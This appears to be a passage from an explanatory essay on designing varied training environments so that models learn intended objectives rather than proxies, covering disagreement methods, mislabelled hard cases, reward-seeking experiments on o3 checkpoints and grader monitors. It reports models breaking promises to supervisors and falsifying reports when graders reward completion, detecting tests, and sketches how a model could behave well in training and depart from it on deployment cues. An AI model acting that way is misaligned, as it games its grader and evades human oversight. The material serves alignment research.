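An unlisted factor does little harm if the generator varies it at random. Suppose the two-box task has 1,000 unlisted details, each of which falls on box A or box B independently of the star. With six levels, one for each row of the array, about 16 of these details would match the star every time by chance. With 100 levels, almost certainly none would. Generating many levels from each row therefore breaks these correlations without anyone having to list the details.

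More levels don't help if the generator ties a detail to the objective, like the shadow that always falls beside the starred box. One way to look for such ties is to train several models that all fit the training data, push them to differ, and see where they disagree. Armstrong and colleagues used this approach in CoinRun and describe two earlier versions from supervised learning. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn introduced DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers and penalizes mutual information between those layers' predictions on a second, unlabelled set of examples. Teney and colleagues instead train a collection of models and penalize alignment between their gradients, so that the models rely on different features.

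Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another. Suppose the star and the red paint coincide in every labelled level of the two-box task but vary independently in the unlabelled ones. If both heads follow the star, each prediction fully determines the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one head follows the star and the other follows the paint, their mutual information is 0. The penalty therefore favours the second pair, and a person can choose between the heads by labelling one level where they disagree.

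The unlabelled levels must contain the variation that the labelled ones lack. If the shadow falls beside the star in both sets, a star head and a shadow head always agree, and the penalty treats them as duplicates. Rare variation may not be enough. If the star and the paint coincide in 99% of the unlabelled levels, the mutual information is still 0.92 bits, so training may select a less plausible rule that disagrees with the star more often.

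The heads can also miss the intended rule. Suppose red and larger both coincide with the star in training. One head could follow color and the other size, which satisfies the penalty equally well. Whenever the heads disagree, one of them must be right on that level, so a designer who labels only one such level would choose a proxy without learning that both heads follow the wrong rule. To find that out, the designer also has to label levels where the heads agree.

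Armstrong and colleagues trained a "prudent" agent without the label, having it maximize the average of its two reward hypotheses. It got the coin in 65% of levels, about halfway between the results of the standard agent and the agent that received the label. Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can often both collect the coin and reach the end. In the two-box task, when the star and the red paint are on different boxes, both boxes have an average value of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

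Disagreement methods are therefore most useful for extending the list of factors. When two models disagree, the designer can look for the feature that explains the disagreement, add it to the table and generate a new array.

### Combinations that nobody can build or label

If a proxy and the intended rule agree in every situation that could ever occur, no environment can separate them, but following the proxy does no harm. The danger comes when situations that would separate them can occur, but the designer can't create them in training. Suppose the star in a robot's training room always glows, so the starred box is always the brighter one. The robot may later meet a star that doesn't glow. The designer could switch off the glow in a simulator and train the robot both there and in the room, but the robot might then learn to follow the star only in simulation.

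In other cases the designer can build the configuration but can't tell which choice deserves the reward. Suppose the intended objective is to give advice that benefits people, and the proxy is to give advice they approve of. Harmful but convincing advice separates the two, and a large data set probably contains plenty of it. But if the designer rewards whatever people approve of, these examples reinforce the proxy.

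Adding more of them can then make matters worse. Say that a share s of the examples separates benefit from approval, and that the designer rewards the beneficial choice in a share a of those. Benefit and approval agree in all the other examples, which the designer labels correctly. The two rules then earn, on average:

- intended objective: 1 − s(1 − a)
- proxy: 1 − sa.

The intended objective earns more than the proxy only if a is above one half. With s = 0.5 and a = 0.3, the intended objective earns 0.65 and the proxy earns 0.85. Reducing s to 0.25 halves the proxy's lead. The separation guarantee assumes a = 1. If the labels in the hard cases are mostly wrong, a covering array that includes those cases by design does more damage than a random sample.

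A partial remedy is to label answers without relying on a judgement of the finished answer. Designers can plant an error in a correct answer, so they know in advance which version is better, or wait to see whether a prediction, such as a weather forecast, comes true. People who know the right answer can also label answers written to persuade people who don't.

These methods supply labels only where someone can eventually check the answer, so the rule "give correct answers where people can check, and convincing ones elsewhere" fits every correctly labelled example. Better checking extends the range of labelled cases, but it can't show what the model has learned to do outside that range. Planted errors also may not resemble the errors that a capable model would use to persuade someone.

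### When the proxy is the reward itself

One proxy is "choose whatever the grader will reward", where the grader is the process that scores a model's answers or actions in training. If the grader always rewards the starred box, this rule and the intended one make the same choice in all 1,024 configurations of the two-box task. If the grader makes a mistake, the two rules make different choices, but training favours the proxy.

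Correcting the grader can stop a model from exploiting a cruder proxy, the score from an automatic test. Suppose the test sometimes rewards a wrong answer, and a person reviews some of these cases and reverses the reward. With no extra penalty, the correct answer earns more on average only if the person catches more than half of these cases. If each wrong answer the person catches also loses 8 points, the break-even catch rate is 10%. Even with these corrections, a model that predicts the final score, including the review, still earns as much as one that pursues the intended objective.

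In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion about training on more varied inputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without doing this, for example by learning good habits for each task. Both kinds of model may behave identically in training, so the researchers measured what happened when they changed a model's beliefs.

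#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

They made two copies of each model and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of Python code and users preferred the alternative. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the basic measure is

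R(grader rewards it, users oppose it) − R(grader opposes it, users prefer it).

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The researchers averaged the difference in log-odds because a percentage near 0 or 100 can't move much further.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. In preliminary trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others shared its preference, so a switch in style could have been an attempt to please users. The documents were also safer than a statement in the prompt, which a capable model might disbelieve or recognize as a test.

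To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

They then studied four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of coding style (three), pair of parties (drawn from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) and direction of preference. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader rose over the run. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two. Preferences between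 the other parties changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better.

Another test had higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete the coding task without breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

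| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. This suggests its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

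These results come from one company's training run, on checkpoints that had no safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking.

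The experiment resembles a covering array in that it treats "what the grader rewards" and "what users prefer" as separate factors and uses the combinations where they conflict. If a designer trained on these conflicts and rewarded the model for siding with users, the process giving the reward would itself be a grader. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

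#### Does more variety favour reward-seeking?

More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

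If training splits 10,000 attempts evenly across 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 1,000 attempts of practice. With 1,000 environments, such a habit gets only 10. A strategy that works in every environment can get practice from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, builds a toy model of this competition. In each attempt, the model either reasons about reward or uses a skill specific to the environment. Both can eventually earn full reward, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out rare and still dominate if there were enough different environments, and it needed more environments the rarer it was at the start.

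The result depends on two assumptions: that reasoning about reward gives an initial advantage on average, and that it transfers between environments at least as well as the specific skills do. The post's model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an AI that reasons about reward, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on the specific skills in every environment, in which case the AI would have to learn it on top of those skills for little benefit. Another pointed out that arithmetic also generalizes well and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

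The intended objective can also be a general strategy, which weakens the argument against covering arrays. "Choose the starred box" works in every row of the table, so the agent practises it in every level. Changing the colours and sizes weakens the rules that depend on them without weakening this one. The argument is stronger when the environments are different tasks, such as fixing software and answering medical questions, and the intended behaviour consists of many separate skills. Even then, "do what the user wants" might transfer as widely as "do what the grader rewards".

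Reducing variety to avoid reward-seeking would also bring back simpler proxies, such as following the red paint. The sensible response is to keep the variety and put more effort into the grader, since every mistake it makes gives reward-seeking an advantage. If the grader is wrong in 2% of levels, a perfect reward-seeker earns 1 and an agent with the intended objective earns 0.98. A short array helps because a person can check the grader's decisions far more thoroughly in levels from 12 configurations than in levels from 864.

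#### Remedies outside the environments

Training against bad behaviour may not remove the motive behind it, because a reward-seeking model could instead learn that the grader penalizes that behaviour in those situations. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy that changes the instructions. If a model is likely to exploit a flawed test, the training prompt permits this, so the model earns the reward without disobeying its instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this narrows the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour but can still lead to undesirable generalization. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a related approach, in which developers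 would try to ensure that any reward-seeking motive produced by flawed training is a relatively harmless one that they designed.

Developers can also look inside the model. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Such tools may detect a motive that behaviour in training can't reveal, but developers have to look for the right one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

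### Cues that never change in training

A covering array can't separate two rules that differ only when a factor takes a value that never appears. If every training level is indoors, the rule "choose the starred box indoors and the red box outdoors" earns full reward in all of them. A designer who notices this can easily fix it by making the setting a factor and adding outdoor levels. Longer episodes helped the apple-collecting agent in the first section in a similar way, because they included periods without monsters.

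The difference between training and deployment is harder to remove. A model could behave as intended during training and pursue something else afterwards. Any deployment situation that the designer adds to training becomes a training situation, so no row of the table can have the value "deployment". But a model can act on this difference only through cues, such as artificial file names, an unusually tidy task or a grading script in its working folder, and the designer can vary these.

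Suppose an agent adds up the evidence that it has been deployed and departs from the intended rule once the total passes a threshold. The total is highest when every cue has its deployment value, so if the agent ever departs from the rule in levels built from these cues, it will do so in that configuration. This single configuration can expose every threshold rule of this kind, however many cues the rule uses, but a strength-2 array might not include it. The configuration has to appear often enough to influence training, and it must contain a situation where departing from the intended rule would change what the agent does.

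Making the environments only partly realistic may achieve little. If training and deployment are equally likely beforehand, seeing ten independent cues that are each twice as likely to appear in deployment gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of deployment. Removing five of the cues still leaves odds of 32 to 1. A cue the designer overlooked can also reveal the difference.

Capable models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In another transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred. This one example doesn't establish how often that happens.

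Designers cannot reliably fake some cues. A model could change its behavior only when it receives a message with a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the private key, or evidence of events that haven't happened yet. The designer can invent such events, but a model with access to outside information may be able to detect that they are false.

For a reward-seeking model, the most important constant cue may be the grader, because every training episode that changes the model has one. The designer can include episodes that appear unmonitored and grade them afterwards, which would penalize a model that misbehaves whenever it sees no sign of oversight. A model that suspects a hidden grader would still behave well in these episodes. The designer can also make deployment more like training by continuing to review a random sample of the model's work and correcting the model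 when it goes wrong. This gives a reward-seeker a reason to behave well as long as it expects the reviews to continue and affect its reward.
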